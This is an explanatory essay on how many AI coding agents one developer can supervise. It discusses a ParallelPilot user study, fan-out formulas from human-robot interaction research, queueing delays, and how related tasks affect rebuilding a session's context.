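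All 14 developers said that keeping track of the sessions took effort. One had concentrated on another window and could no longer remember, or even find, what they had asked the agent in the first window to do. Half of the developers kept text files of decisions and outcomes, partly to help them recover their place. Developers also missed errors and questions, and sometimes discovered much later that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

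Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool for developers running several agents. It identifies which tasks can safely run side by side, keeps a summary of each session, and has a dashboard that flags any agent that has finished, stalled or asked a question. They tested it in August 2026 with 16 developers, 15 of whom were still fairly new to running several agents. In a survey before the test, 14 of the 16 said switching between sessions was mentally taxing. Eleven reported difficulty recalling what a session had already done, and 15 reported trouble reconstructing agents' decisions.

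Each developer worked on two small applications for up to 20 minutes each, one with ParallelPilot and one without. Each application came with six tickets, each briefly describing a feature to build. Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with the tool (0.445 compared with 0.272) and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much switching disrupted their focus at 2.7 with the tool and 4.5 without it.

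The higher throughput is weak evidence that returning became faster. Developers whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most also tended to gain most in throughput, but improved ratings of monitoring and switching weren't associated with a significant gain. This suggests that the tool helped mostly by preventing agents from interfering with each other. The sample of 16 people is too small to settle the question. The developers also didn't have to review any code, the part of returning that takes the most reading.

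Nobody timed how long the developers took to recover a session's context. The paper lists easier context recovery among the benefits participants reported, but the survey after each task had no direct question about it. The closest ratings were for how disruptive switching was and whether developers knew what each agent was working on. Developers rated the session logs, which are meant for recovering context, 5.1 out of 7 for usefulness, the lowest of the tool's four main features. Long and colleagues acknowledge that 20 minutes may be too short to show the full cost, because people can still remember most of what happened.

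Perceived control rose from 3.9 to 4.3, which was not a significant increase. Developers noticed much more reliably when an agent needed them, but they didn't feel more successful at correcting it. Two said that when they worked their usual way, they strengthened their memory of a session each time they switched to it and worked out how far it had got. Another said that using the tool meant giving up their own mental picture of the work.

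If they are right, a developer who reconstructs a session at every visit also rehearses its goal, which should speed up later returns. Only glancing at a dashboard avoids the rebuild time, but the developer may need longer when an agent asks something the summary doesn't answer.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots use a simple formula to estimate how many robots one person can supervise at once, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody pays attention to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot before it can work alone again. The formula is:

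*fan-out* = *neglect time* / *interaction time* + 1

The fraction is the number of other robots the person can deal with while the first works alone, and the 1 is the first robot. Olsen and Goodrich use the term "interaction effort" because most of the effort is mental and therefore hard to time.

An agent's neglect time is how long it runs between two checkpoints. If an agent runs alone for ten minutes and each request takes 90 seconds to review, fan-out is 600/90 + 1, or about 7.7. If the reviewer also needs 60 seconds to rebuild context on each return, interaction time rises to 150 seconds and fan-out falls to 600/150 + 1, or 5. The extra minute per return reduces the number of agents the reviewer can supervise by more than a third.

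The formula in Olsen and Wood (2004), *Fan-out*, omits the added 1 when a robot stands idle while the person deals with it. The result is then the average number of robots at work. An agent waiting at a checkpoint is also idle, so on average four of the five agents are working while the fifth waits for the reviewer to finish.

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recovering its goals and problems, deciding what to do, and giving the command. The second part is close to what a reviewer does during rebuild time. In their experience, giving the command is only a minor part of the total when someone supervises several robots, so a faster approval button would do little to increase fan-out.

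They also expect interaction time, which the formula treats as fixed, to increase with the number of robots, because the person has more robots to monitor and more situations to keep apart. Suppose a request takes 90 seconds to handle with one agent, and each additional agent adds ten seconds to every return. Fan-out is then about 5.5 instead of 7.7. Nobody has measured this increase for people reviewing agents.

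Neglect time can also be shorter than it seems. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by letting simulated robots run until they reached their goal or stopped making progress. This consistently overestimated how long people left the robots alone, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and gave shorter goals to robots they didn't trust. Similarly, a developer who checks on a ten-minute run after four minutes has a neglect time of four minutes. If each check took the full 150 seconds, fan-out would be 2.6.

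### Agents that wait in a queue

A fan-out of five also requires each agent to stop just as the reviewer finishes with the previous one. In practice, some agents finish early and others late, so two or three may need the reviewer at once, while at other times none do. Later versions of the model therefore take the time robots spend waiting for attention and add it to the interaction time.

If a reviewer handles five agents, with random run times that average ten minutes and random review times that average 150 seconds, including the minute of rebuilding, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about three minutes before the reviewer opens each request. The reviewer is still idle about 20% of the time, because the requests come in clusters. On average, 3.2 agents are working, compared with four if no request had to wait.

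Waiting also lengthens the gap before the reviewer returns to each agent from ten minutes to about 13, which gives the reviewer more time to forget the agent's goal. If rebuilding then takes longer, the next request in the queue waits longer too. The calculation assumes a fixed average review time, so it omits this effect and the real loss could be larger.

Even a perfectly timed schedule for five agents would leave the reviewer no time for anything else. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that a robot's autonomy gives its supervisor free time, which can be used for other tasks as well as for supervising more robots. The developer with a bug report uses that time for their own work, so they have to resume the bug report after each checkpoint. A reviewer who handles only agents avoids this second lag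 and can go straight to the next request, but does no other work.

### Similar tasks or unrelated ones

None of these studies tested whether returning to an agent is harder after working with a similar agent than after doing something unrelated. The memory-for-goals model gives a reason to expect more trouble with similar tasks, because a retrieval cue works best when it is linked to few goals. If three agents are changing the same application, the name of a file or test may remind the developer of the wrong agent's task.

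Similar tasks could also make returning easier. A developer who stays within one application doesn't have to recall how a second one works, and what they learn while reviewing one agent may help them understand another. One of the developers that Long and colleagues interviewed said that running sessions on separate features quickly left their brain "fried". Two others gave each agent a separate project to keep the agents from making conflicting changes, not because they found separate projects easier to remember.

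All six tickets in each session of the ParallelPilot experiment belonged to the same application, so the experiment could not compare related with unrelated work. Timing alone might also be misleading. If two agents are both migrating login records, a developer could immediately recognise one agent's request to delete a table, but mistakenly approve it because they remember that the other agent is working on a test database.
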